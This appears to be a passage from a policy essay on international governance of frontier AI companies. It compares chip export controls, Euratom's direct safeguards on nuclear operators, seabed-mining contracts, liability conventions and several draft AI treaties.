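Manus should have been one of the easiest AI companies to move out of China. It had no frontier model of its own, because its agents run on other companies' models, and on paper it had become a Singaporean company. China still had enough power over its founders and technology to cancel its sale to an American company. The case is weaker evidence that a government would act this way to enforce safety rules. China wanted to keep valuable technology from the United States, and a government may try much less hard to stop a company that leaves to avoid a safety test.

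The companies now at the frontier therefore seem unlikely to relocate entirely. They can more easily stay at home and carry out a particular activity in another state, as the company in the A-B-C case did with its training run. Founders could also choose a state with lax rules from the start. Another option is to turn to a different body of law, as a Canadian seabed mining company did in using American law when the international process was slow.

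### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification as a way to make lax states unattractive to AI companies. An International AI Organization would certify a whole country if its regulation of AI companies met a common minimum standard. National regulators would still deal with the companies, which should reduce the fear that international inspectors will steal the companies' secrets. A country that lacks the experts to monitor its companies could ask the organization to do it.

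Certified countries would ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified country was used anywhere in the supply chain. They could also stop exporting specialized chips to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification after some lead time. A government that kept trading would then risk its own certificate, whereas under ordinary sanctions each government is tempted to keep trading and leave the punishment to others.

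In the A-B-C case, suppose A and C are certified and B is not. A must block chip sales to B, and both A and C must bar any model trained there from their markets. The company could still train in B with chips it already had, but it would lose both markets. B would lose the data center business unless it passed an adequate law.

The import ban would be much easier to apply to a model sold under its own name than to products made using it. A customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model wrote part of the software in a car. Governments would have to rely on manufacturers' declarations, or limit the ban to AI services and a few sensitive products. The ban would be even harder to apply to an openly published model, because anyone in a certified country can download it and there is no importer to punish.

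The scheme also leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for purposes such as defense and intelligence. Trager and colleagues would start with civilian AI because companies lead the field, serious risks will probably appear there first, and military agreements will take longer. Civilian inspection could also be practice for military agreements. This is a reasonable first step, but it leaves the same loophole as a national security exclusion.

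### Whether this kind of pressure works

The proposal borrows from three bodies that set standards for air travel, shipping and the prevention of money laundering. None of them can close an airport, detain a ship or shut a bank. They rely on states and markets to press for compliance, and the results depend on what the weaker state stands to lose.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) writes the rules for shipping and audits how governments carry them out, but the European port inspections gave many flag states a reason to care about those rules.

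The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits each country's ability to supervise its airlines. In 2015 it publicly flagged Thailand for serious safety concerns. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred new Thai services there. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025. The pressure worked because Thai airlines needed foreign airports, and because foreign governments could make their own judgment instead of waiting for ICAO.

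The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the system can fail when a powerful regulator is at fault. Other countries largely relied on American approval of the aircraft, and the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. After the second, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. An AI certificate would have the same weakness if the American regulator depended on OpenAI or Anthropic to test their own models.

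The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey list" and the worst on a "black list." Banks become warier of customers in listed countries. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP, although some earlier research on blacklists found little effect. Governments still act as if listing matters. The United Arab Emirates, which hopes to become a center for AI computing, tightened its controls after it was grey-listed in 2022 and was removed from the list in 2024.

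But countries can pass the required laws without catching many criminals. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 percent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and rules, but that their results in practice were much worse. Pressure also does little to countries that are already cut off from global finance, such as North Korea, or powerful enough to have allies among the FATF's members. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF never put the country on its grey list.

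The ozone treaty of 1987 is a more encouraging precedent. It restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with nonmembers, and every UN member eventually joined. Trager and colleagues point out that American industry supported it partly because companies under strict rules at home wanted foreign competitors to face them too. Richer members also paid poorer ones to switch to available substitutes, whereas no one has a safe substitute for frontier AI that does the same work.

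### Controls on chips and cloud access

Export controls already let one government restrict companies far outside its territory. The most ambitious example is the American rule of November 19, 2026, on remote access to chips. American law had long required a license to ship advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country and use them over the internet. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule was meant to keep such arrangements from circumventing the existing restrictions.

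The rule requires a license to send covered chips to any data center in the world if the seller knows that the center will provide a large amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a processing score of 12 million. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so:

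12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is far smaller than the clusters that train frontier models. Data centers that share work as a unit count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing the chips among linked buildings. The rule also applies if a data center's owner starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive, according to Morrison Foerster.

Counting the ultimate parent prevents a company from avoiding regulation by acting through a subsidiary. In May 2026 the American government had to clarify that the parent counts in ordinary chip sales. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy advanced chips without the required licenses. Guidance from BIS (2026) stated that a license was necessary whenever the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. A bureau spokesperson said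 this had been the law since 2023.

In a typical case under the new rule, a Malaysian company owns a data center in Malaysia and rents it to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company. The United States claims authority because the chips contain or depend on American technology. This stretches the usual grounds for jurisdiction, and American allies have fought such claims before. In 1982 President Reagan forbade European companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline if they were American subsidiaries or used American technology under license. Britain ordered companies to ignore the ban, a Dutch court required one American-owned firm to deliver its equipment, and Reagan lifted the ban within months.

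The United States has more leverage over AI chips, because buyers have no equally good supplier. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions." An operator that expects to buy new chips every few years has good reason to comply, so the United States doesn't need to send anyone to Malaysia to enforce the rule.

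Seeing what customers do with the chips is harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that cloud companies' billing records already contain much of the necessary information, and that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates. But nobody has systematically tested such software against a customer who disguises the work, and it becomes less accurate when the customer spreads training over several providers. A customer can use providers in several countries to stay below each one's reporting threshold.

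Chips could instead count their own operations and stop when a license ran out. Existing Nvidia chips contain counters, but these are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. By then China may be making competitive chips without such counters. The same deadline applies to the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, which would turn chip controls into a treaty.

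China's draft controls would restrict exports of Chinese models and know-how. They would cover sales and foreign licensing of restricted technology, transfers of control to foreigners, and the installation of unpublished restricted models on computers abroad. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they would ban some exports outright, including models trained on the state's most sensitive data. Public comment closed on November 15, and exporters of the listed technologies must register in the meantime.

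AsiaOne notes that the draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. That exemption protects Chinese companies' foreign sales, but it would also let the attacker in the A-B-C case use a restricted model without a license. China might go further. Earlier in 2026, officials and companies including Alibaba discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models.

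The American rule and the Chinese draft both show that a state can regulate its technology across borders and through chains of subsidiaries, which considerably narrows the gap left by territorial jurisdiction. Neither would stop a company from training a dangerous model in the company's home country. A treaty would need similar tools, but the governments that have them have so far used them mainly to stay ahead of each other.

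### Would rivals certify each other?

The United States and China judge each other's regulators in less sensitive fields. Both belong to the FATF, whose members assess one another, and their aviation authorities accept some of each other's safety work. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting advanced AI incidents. So a certificate between rivals is possible in principle, especially if it rests on facts outsiders can check, such as whether a regulator exists, whether it has inspected every declared data center and how many incidents it has reported.

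Certifying that a regulator is honest would be much harder. American officials would suspect that Chinese inspectors took orders from the Communist Party, and Chinese officials would suspect that the White House could have an American license changed. Either government could use the certifying body to embarrass the other. Trager and colleagues anticipate political abuse and attempts to obtain laboratories' technology, and they want a board that includes independent experts as well as governments with and without frontier companies. A mixed board might judge more fairly, but it could not make the United States act on a finding in China's favor.

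The penalty for losing a certificate is also weak between the United States and China, because much of it is already in force. The United States restricts China's access to its best chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. If the United States would withhold chips whether or not China passed the audit, the threat gives China no reason to pass. The United States would have to offer more chips in return for certification. Its current controls exist largely to keep those chips away from Chinese companies, and many American politicians would see the offer as arming a competitor. The two governments could instead certify each other as a diplomatic favor, and other countries would then be unable to rely on the certificates.

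Certification is more likely to work with countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They want chips, investment and foreign customers, and would find it hard to lose both the American and Chinese markets. They also host data centers that companies might otherwise use to avoid stricter rules.

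## Treaty duties placed directly on companies

Even in a certified country, companies answer only to their own government, which other countries may not trust. A treaty could bypass that government by placing a direct obligation on the company, meaning a duty that comes from the treaty itself, or from a body the treaty creates, without a national law in between. Governments have tried this for nuclear fuel, seabed mining and oil spills, with uneven results.

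States can create such duties. The International Criminal Court, for example, can try a person for genocide even if that person's country never made it a crime. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids any "natural or juridical person," a phrase that includes companies, from appropriating any part of the deep seabed.

Someone must also be able to enforce the duty. An international body might have the power to punish the company, or national courts might apply the treaty. Dutch judges can apply a treaty rule directly if it is precise enough, but British judges need an act of Parliament first. American judges sometimes need an act of Congress, as the Supreme Court noted in *Bond* about the chemical weapons convention.

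A company can have duties under a treaty without joining it, just as drivers must obey traffic laws they never signed. A company cannot join the usual kind of treaty, but it can sign a contract with an international organization. The contract makes the company's consent explicit and gives the company rights it may be able to defend in court.

### Euratom and nuclear operators

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, dates from 1957. It began with six countries and now includes all 27 members of the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, runs its safeguards.

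The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear plant to describe it to the European Commission. The operator must also keep records that account for its nuclear material and present them to the Commission. The operator then tells its own government what it has reported. In the IAEA's system, the government receives the company's figures first and writes the reports itself, so a dishonest government could change the figures.

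The Commission's inspectors may visit any place at any time, and see any data or person, as far as their task requires. A government can send officials with them, but the officials may not delay the work. If a company refuses entry, the Commission applies to the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can order the inspection itself and seek the president's approval afterward. National authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

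The Commission can also punish the company. In order of severity, it may:

- issue a warning;
- withdraw special benefits, such as financial or technical help;
- put the company under outside administration for up to four months;
- take away some or all of its nuclear material.

Euratom cannot impose fines. Taking a company's material is legally easier than it sounds, because Euratom formally owns the plutonium and enriched uranium under its safeguards, although companies that lawfully hold it have an unlimited right to use it. The same duties and sanctions apply to uranium ore and natural uranium, which Euratom does not own, so its ownership of the other materials does not show that arms control needs public ownership.

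### Three boxes of uranium

In 1990 the Commission of the European Communities put Advanced Nuclear Fuels under administration over a mistake. The company made reactor fuel in Lingen, West Germany, and had about 200 employees. The facts are in *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), a European Court of Justice order from that December.

On May 8, workers moved a pallet carrying four boxes of uranium to take out one of them. Someone then left the pallet outside by mistake, near the storage area for empty containers, and forgot about it. The three remaining boxes together weighed about 147 kilograms. Their uranium was between 2.7 and 3.95 percent enriched, which is suitable for a power reactor and far below bomb grade.

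Three days later another employee loaded the pallet onto a truck with 72 empty containers for the parent company in Richland, Washington. The employee in charge noticed labels warning of radioactive material, but because the containers stood in the area for empty ones, he replaced the warnings with labels saying they were empty. The truck went to Luxembourg's airport, and a cargo plane flew the uranium to Seattle. Staff in Richland found it on May 15 during a routine radiation check. The seals showed that nobody had removed any of it.

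The German company told the Commission the next day. On August 1 the Commission found that the company had failed to give advance notice of an export and had broken two sets of record-keeping rules. It put the company under administration from August 21 to December 21, but only for safeguards matters, so the managers still ran the rest of the business. The administrators were to help set up a computer system for monitoring the material.

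The company asked the court in October to annul the decision. It argued that it had already tightened its procedures, partly on the orders of the state government of Lower Saxony, and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. An appeal suspends a Euratom sanction unless the court decides otherwise, so the Commission asked for immediate enforcement. The company did not oppose letting the administrators finish their four months.

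The judges acknowledged that the company had received more than 350 uranium shipments from Richland since 1979 and had never before made such an error when returning the containers. But the company did not notice that the uranium was gone until outsiders told it. On December 7, two weeks before the administration was due to end, the court ordered immediate enforcement. It dismissed the company's appeal in 1993.

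Under a treaty, an international body had put its own people in charge of part of a private company over a clerical accident that harmed nobody. No other arms control system has a comparable power over companies. But this was an easy case, because the company reported itself, accepted the facts and cooperated. The treaty also required the Commission to agree with West Germany on who the administrators would be. The case is therefore weak evidence of how Euratom would deal with a company that hid material with its government's help.

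Euratom also uses its powers on state-owned operators. In 2006 the Commission formally warned the state-owned company running Britain's Sellafield site about how it accounted for nuclear material. In 2004 it had ordered the British government to deal with an old storage pond there, where radiation and murky water kept inspectors from checking the material properly.

### The 2025 rules and the defense exemption

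The treaty leaves the details to regulations. The latest, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), applies to "any person or undertaking" that sets up or operates a nuclear installation. It is binding in every member state without a national law to implement it. If a foreign company controls a plant, the plant's local managers must carry out the duties. A similar rule for AI would give inspectors someone to deal with at an American company's data center in Ireland.

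A company planning a major new plant must now send the Commission a preliminary description as soon as it has settled the main features of the design. Inspectors can then ask for room for cameras and seals before construction starts. An AI regulator would benefit from the same early notice, because secure record-keeping is much easier to build into a data center than to add later.

Euratom's slow pace of revision would suit AI less well, because an AI rule that took this long to revise would be obsolete for most of its life. The European Commission (2025) explained that a 2022 evaluation had found the 2005 regulation gradually losing effectiveness, mostly because of changes in technology and the nuclear industry. The Commission proposed a replacement in December 2023, and it took effect in July 2025. Some of the new reporting forms apply only from October 2028.

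The regulation does not cover plants or material that France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, has assigned to defense. Some French plants handle civil and military material at the same time. The civil material in these plants remains under safeguards, though France can restrict access to parts of the plant for national security. This exemption is narrower than one covering the whole site. An AI treaty could use the same approach for a data center that runs both civil and military work, but not for a single model that serves both.

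### Contracts for the deep seabed

Mining companies can make agreements in their own name with an international body, the International Seabed Authority. The Authority has regulated mining since 1994 on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which the Law of the Sea convention calls the Area. The Area holds nickel, copper and cobalt in lumps called nodules, and the convention declares these resources the common heritage of humankind. The Authority has 171 member states plus the European Union, according to *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), an overview from the German research institute RIFS.

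A company that wants to explore the seabed needs a contract with the Authority and a sponsoring state. The state must be a party to the convention, and the company must have that state's nationality or be under the effective control of the state or its nationals. The contract gives the company exclusive rights to explore a block of seabed. In return, the company must submit reports, carry out environmental studies and follow the Authority's rules. The Authority can fine a company that breaks the rules, and it can suspend or end the contract for serious, persistent and willful violations. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, a special court in Hamburg, hears disputes, and its final decisions on these contracts are enforceable in every member state.

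The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Nobody has permission to mine yet. The Authority has rules for exploring three kinds of deposit, but its members have not agreed on rules for extraction, and RIFS expects negotiations to continue into 2027. The Authority has therefore never regulated a full-scale mine.

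### What the sponsoring state owes

Nauru, a Pacific island country with about 12,000 people, sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). Nauru worried that an accident might leave it with costs larger than its economy, and in 2010 it proposed that the Authority ask the Chamber what a sponsor's duties were. The Chamber, which is part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), answered in an advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011).

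A sponsoring state must exercise due diligence over its company, but it does not have to guarantee that the company will comply. It must pass laws to do this, because outsiders could not easily tell from a private contract whether the state was meeting its obligation. The state also has duties of its own, such as taking a precautionary approach and ensuring that the company assesses the environmental impact of its work.

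The company is liable for damage caused by its wrongful acts. The sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure led to the damage. The Chamber recognized that a loss could therefore go uncompensated if the state had met its duties and the company ran out of money. It suggested a trust fund to cover such losses.

The Chamber also held that rich and poor sponsors owe the same duties in general, though a poor country may have less scientific capacity to take precautions. If poor countries were held to a lower standard, companies could look for "sponsoring States of convenience," the seabed equivalent of flags of convenience. An AI treaty would need the same rule, since a small country could easily register a frontier company without employing anyone able to test its models.

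### The Metals Company finds another regulator

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, now owns NORI and a second contractor that Tonga sponsors. In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The Metals Company soon applied for American permits through a US subsidiary.

The United States never joined the Law of the Sea convention. The law firm Gibson Dunn's note *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule* (2026) explains that the country has its own system for deep-sea mining under a 1980 act, with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issuing licenses to explore and permits to mine. In January 2026 the agency issued a new rule to streamline the process.

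The Authority's council responded in July 2025 by ordering an inquiry into whether contractors were respecting the international system. According to ITLOS's *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), all 21 contractors replied that nothing they had done put them at risk of breaking their contracts. The Authority's expert commission questioned two of them further. It asked NORI whether it was directly or indirectly helping anyone to take seabed resources outside the convention, and whether it had shared its exploration data with outsiders.

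NORI complained that the commission would not explain the procedure or the legal basis for the questions. In June 2026, NORI and its sister company each sued the Authority. These were the first disputes between parties that the Chamber had heard. On July 18, the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process, explain its procedures and questions, and give NORI a reasonable time to answer. It did not grant NORI's request to suspend the inquiry.

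Two days later the Authority's council extended NORI's contract for five years, according to PINA, a Pacific news agency. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Authority had found NORI met all the criteria for renewal. The inquiry continues without a clear deadline, and The Metals Company keeps its international contracts while it pursues American permits.

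The American process has moved further. NOAA certified one of the company's exploration applications, and in September conservation groups sued, arguing that the agency had illegally withheld the relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). On November 9 the company said it expected a decision on a combined license and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

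Members of the Authority still have some power over the company. Its home state, Canada, is a party to the convention, and so is Switzerland, home to Allseas, the contractor whose ship would collect the nodules. Members could also refuse to buy or process the metal. They unanimously support the Authority's exclusive right to regulate seabed mining, according to IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules*, and have discussed asking the Chamber whether mining outside the system is legal.

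The company's contracts gave the Authority a right to question it, but they could not make the United States a member. Because the seabed is in a fixed place, everyone can at least locate the area a rival permit covers. But an AI laboratory with a similar contract could set up a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty, and the international agency might not know which data center to ask about.

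### Making companies pay for accidents

Civil liability conventions for nuclear accidents and oil spills are treaties that set in advance which company must compensate the victims. Governments usually carry them out through national laws, but the treaty itself settles who pays, so a country can't simply leave victims to argue about fault under its ordinary law.

The main nuclear liability conventions are the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage of 1963. Under both, the operator of the plant pays even if it did nothing wrong (strict liability). Victims can claim only from the operator, not from the company that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve (channeling). Claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened.

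The oil system began after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. The shipowner is strictly liable and must carry insurance. Member states must turn away tankers without enough insurance from their ports, even those registered in countries outside the convention. A separate fund pays when the owner's share runs out. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea owe contributions directly to the fund.

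| | Nuclear plants in Paris Convention countries | Oil tankers under the 1992 conventions |
|---|---|---|
| First to pay | Plant operator, at least €700 million | Shipowner, up to about $125 million depending on the ship's size |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Yes, for ships carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil |
| Further money | €500 million from the plant's home state, then €300 million from all members of a supplementary convention | An oil importers' fund, to a total of just under $300 million, or about $1 billion in countries that joined a further fund |
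| If a terrorist caused the damage | Operator still pays | Owner is exempt if the attack was the only cause, but the fund can pay |

Caps helped persuade companies and insurers to enter these industries, but the damage from a large accident can far exceed them. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the convention's limit was about €172 million, and Spanish courts later put the damage at over €1.5 billion. Japan's Fukushima plant was insured for 120 billion yen. Compensation after the 2011 accident has passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and the operator could pay only because the government financed it.

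Conventions also do not bind countries that have not joined them. The Soviet Union had joined neither nuclear convention when its reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to foreign victims.

### Lessons for AI liability

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) examines which features of these systems and of international vaccine-injury schemes could be applied to AI. Tran sees promise in strict liability, pooled funds and layered private and public coverage, because victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a model that even its makers poorly understand. The paper does not propose a specific institution.

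Many of Tran's doubts are about channeling liability to one party. A nuclear operator is a large company, easily identified by its plant. In AI, a small firm might adapt a big developer's model and sell it to a hospital, and Tran thinks it may be almost impossible to decide which of them should be liable. Governments would also have to define an "AI incident," and poorer countries may lack insurance markets. If states paid for losses above a certain level, the public would carry the risk of the largest losses while companies kept the profits.

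For catastrophic harm from frontier models, channeling looks easier than Tran suggests. Only a few companies train such models, most of them are rich, and they are best placed to test a model before release. The treaty could make the original developer pay for a defined class of disasters and leave ordinary harms to national law. Open weights would still be a problem because the developer cannot control what others do to the model after publication. Making the developer liable anyway would strongly discourage publication, which some governments would welcome and others would see as a reason to reject the treaty.

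In the A-B-C case, a criminal uses a company's model to attack a hospital, so who pays would depend on how the rule treats deliberate attacks. Under the nuclear rule, the developer would pay State C's victims. Under the oil rule, the developer would be exempt if the criminal was the only cause, and the victims would depend on a fund. The nuclear rule seems a better fit if the main worry is misuse, because it gives the developer a reason to prevent it.

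AI companies also have a weaker case for a liability cap than nuclear firms did. Tran recounts that American firms hesitated to build nuclear plants until Congress limited their liability in 1957. Frontier AI developers have raised enormous sums without such protection. Requiring high insurance coverage without capping liability would still leave some losses unpaid, but companies would have no guarantee in advance that someone else would pay them.

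Liability can't replace a limit on dangerous training, since a rich company might decide the risk was worth the money. Compulsory insurance is more useful for arms control if the insurer requires safety test results before selling a policy. Governments could then refuse data center space or market access to a developer without an insurance certificate, much as ports turn away uninsured tankers.

### The human rights negotiations

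Governments have been negotiating a treaty on business and human rights at the United Nations since 2014. Ecuador and South Africa led the proposal, which passed the Human Rights Council by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. China and Russia voted for it, while the United States and the EU members on the council voted against.

Supporters wanted to deal with companies that abuse workers or poison land in one country and keep their money in another. A 2017 outline included obligations for companies themselves. The first full draft, in 2018, dropped those obligations and required states to regulate companies and give victims access to courts. Later drafts have done the same. By the end of 2025, negotiators had held eleven annual sessions without finishing the treaty.

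The retreat repeated an earlier one over human rights. In 2003 a UN expert body approved norms that would have given companies direct human rights duties. Business groups and many governments objected, and the following year the UN's human rights commission declared that the text had no legal standing. The principles that replaced it in 2011 refer to a state's "duty" to protect human rights but only a company's "responsibility" to respect them, and that responsibility is not legally binding.

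These negotiations are an imperfect guide to AI because they cover nearly every kind of business and a wide range of harms, whereas an AI treaty could apply to a dozen companies and a few specific activities. But governments have repeatedly preferred to promise that they would control their companies rather than let an international rule bind those companies directly.

### Companies before international courts

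International courts have little experience of judging companies. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried executives of IG Farben, the chemical company that had built a factory at Auschwitz, and convicted thirteen of them. The company itself was not a defendant, but the Allies seized it and broke it up by decree.

When governments negotiated the International Criminal Court in 1998, France proposed letting it try companies as well as people. The negotiators could not agree, partly because many countries' criminal law did not apply to companies. The court can therefore try an AI company's chief executive, but not the company itself, for a crime within its jurisdiction.

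A small exception came from the UN-backed tribunal for the 2005 assassination of Lebanon's former prime minister. Its judges decided they could try companies for contempt of court, and in 2016 they fined a Lebanese newspaper company €6,000 for publishing information about supposed witnesses. African governments adopted a protocol in 2014 that would give a regional court criminal jurisdiction over companies, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

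Companies appear in international proceedings much more often as claimants than as respondents. Investment treaties let foreign investors take governments to arbitration, and investors have brought more than 1,300 known cases. In *Urbaser v. Argentina*, a 2016 case about a water company, arbitrators accepted that a company could have some human rights obligations under international law but rejected Argentina's claim against the investors. An AI company might use an investment treaty to seek compensation from a country that shut down its data center. An AI treaty should therefore state that enforcing its limits does not entitle investors to compensation.

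### The case for direct duties on AI companies

If a treaty directly required companies from member states to report large training runs to an international inspectorate before starting them, the duty would apply to every company from the same day and in the same words. It would not have to wait for dozens of legislatures, some of which would act late or weaken the rule, as happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

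Direct reporting would help even more with the knowledge gap. Rival governments have good reason to doubt each other's reports, particularly if a laboratory is helping its country stay ahead. If OpenAI and DeepSeek each had to send their records straight to the inspectorate, neither government could quietly alter them first. A company might still lie under pressure from its government, but more people would have to take part, and some of them might reveal it.

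The duty could also apply to the company's work abroad. In the A-B-C case, the company would have to report its training in State B because it came from State A, whether or not B had joined the treaty. The inspectorate could not enter the building in B without B's permission, but it would know the building existed, and State A could punish the company for failing to report.

### Consent, local power and influence

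A direct duty still depends on state consent, because states write the treaty, decide whether to join and can usually leave. The US and Chinese governments would have to let an international body give orders to companies that both regard as vital to national security. Two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve the treaty, and senators wanted protection even from chemical weapons inspectors, who had no direct power over companies. The Chinese government is unlikely to want foreigners to have authority over DeepSeek that Chinese courts could not override.

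The inspectorate would also need local help, because it would have no police to force entry if a company refused to let it in. Euratom avoids this problem because national authorities must let its inspectors in and make sure its sanctions take effect. If the American government supported a company's refusal, an AI inspectorate's only recourse would be a complaint against the United States, as under an ordinary treaty.

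Direct duties on companies could weaken pressure on governments, because a state might say that the duty belongs to the company and that the inspectorate should enforce it. The seabed system guards against this by giving the sponsoring state duties as well, and an AI treaty should do the same.

Companies with direct duties will also ask for a say in the rules. Greenpeace International (2026) criticized the Seabed Authority's council for letting mining contractors take part in its work as observers, saying this would increase the industry's influence. AI companies would have even more influence, because they employ most of the people who understand the models. An inspectorate would have to consult them on technical matters, but it could publish their requests and exclude them from decisions on where to set the limits.

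NORI's lawsuit shows that a company can also gain power under direct rules by challenging its regulator, and a rich company can do so often. During a three-month dispute over procedure, an AI company could finish the training run that inspectors wanted to examine. But American and Chinese companies would be foolish to accept orders they could not challenge from an inspectorate whose staff might favor a rival. Euratom's three-day limit for a ruling on a blocked inspection is a sensible compromise. Under the treaty, inspectors could enter first and the company could object afterward.

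### Why Euratom worked, and what AI has of it

Euratom had several advantages. Its members were building a common market and had already agreed to common institutions, including a court whose rulings their own judges would follow. Members could also get American uranium without American inspectors, because the United States agreed in 1958 to supply reactors and fuel and let Euratom carry out the safeguards itself. Operators had large plants that they could not move, handled material that inspectors could weigh, and needed government permission to operate. France kept its weapons program outside the system.

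Frontier AI has some of these advantages, because it has few developers and they rely on very large data centers. Control over advanced chips could serve the same purpose as control over uranium did in Europe, with access offered as a reward for joining and withheld from a company that breaks the rules. But inspectors would find AI harder to measure than uranium.

A more serious obstacle is that the United States and China share no court or executive body with power over their companies, and neither seems likely to create one for its most valuable industry. The European Commission already has direct powers over AI developers under the AI Act, and the EU could turn new treaty duties into a regulation that applied in all its member states at once. Such a regulation would affect American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but only as far as they valued the European market.

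Washington and Beijing might accept a more limited version. Each could keep the power to license and punish its own companies, while requiring them by law to send certain records to the inspectorate and the government at the same time. The treaty would not strictly bind companies directly, since their duty would come from national law, but the arrangement would still copy one of Euratom's most useful features, that the government cannot edit a company's report before the inspectors see it.

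## How draft AI treaties would reach companies

Governments have not published a draft treaty on frontier AI, but researchers have written several. In each one, states make promises and must then control their companies. The drafts differ on who checks the companies' work, and even more on what other countries may do when a government sides with its company.

The longest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with today's methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it, perhaps for decades. They admit that they are not well versed in international law and that the political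 will for such an agreement does not exist yet. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders. This version has the same training limits but gives more power to an international agency.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a much shorter treaty text. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes institutions instead of drafting clauses. National regulators would approve large training runs, an international agency would monitor companies and their data centers, and a Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that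 would let companies keep training large models unless government testers found the risk unacceptable.

| Proposal | What the state must do | Who inspects | What the company faces | If its state protects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban training above 10²⁴ operations and some AI research | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | A halted run, and national penalties for banned research | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |
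| Miotti | Ban models above 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹ | Nobody at first; members report their own hardware | Whatever national law provides | Negotiation, or a report to the UN Security Council |
| Belfield | Review and perhaps approve runs above about 10²⁶ operations | National regulators and an international agency | No permission and no large stock of advanced chips | Other countries stop selling it advanced chips |
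| Scholefield and colleagues | Pause models that testers judge too risky | National AI safety institutes, perhaps with an international inspectorate | A pause | No specific penalty |

### What a legislature would have to pass

Under Scher and colleagues' Article IV, a state may not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction", which includes private companies, to carry out a training run above the cap. The cap is low enough that DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, used about three times the permitted number of operations, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used 38 times that number. Companies could keep running older models, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed the cap by mid-2025, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

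Miotti's treaty also prohibits the possession and use of models above the cap. Meta published the Llama weights, so every member country would have to act against anyone within its borders who had kept a copy. Scher and colleagues think it is too late to stop people from using published models and try only to prevent large modifications.

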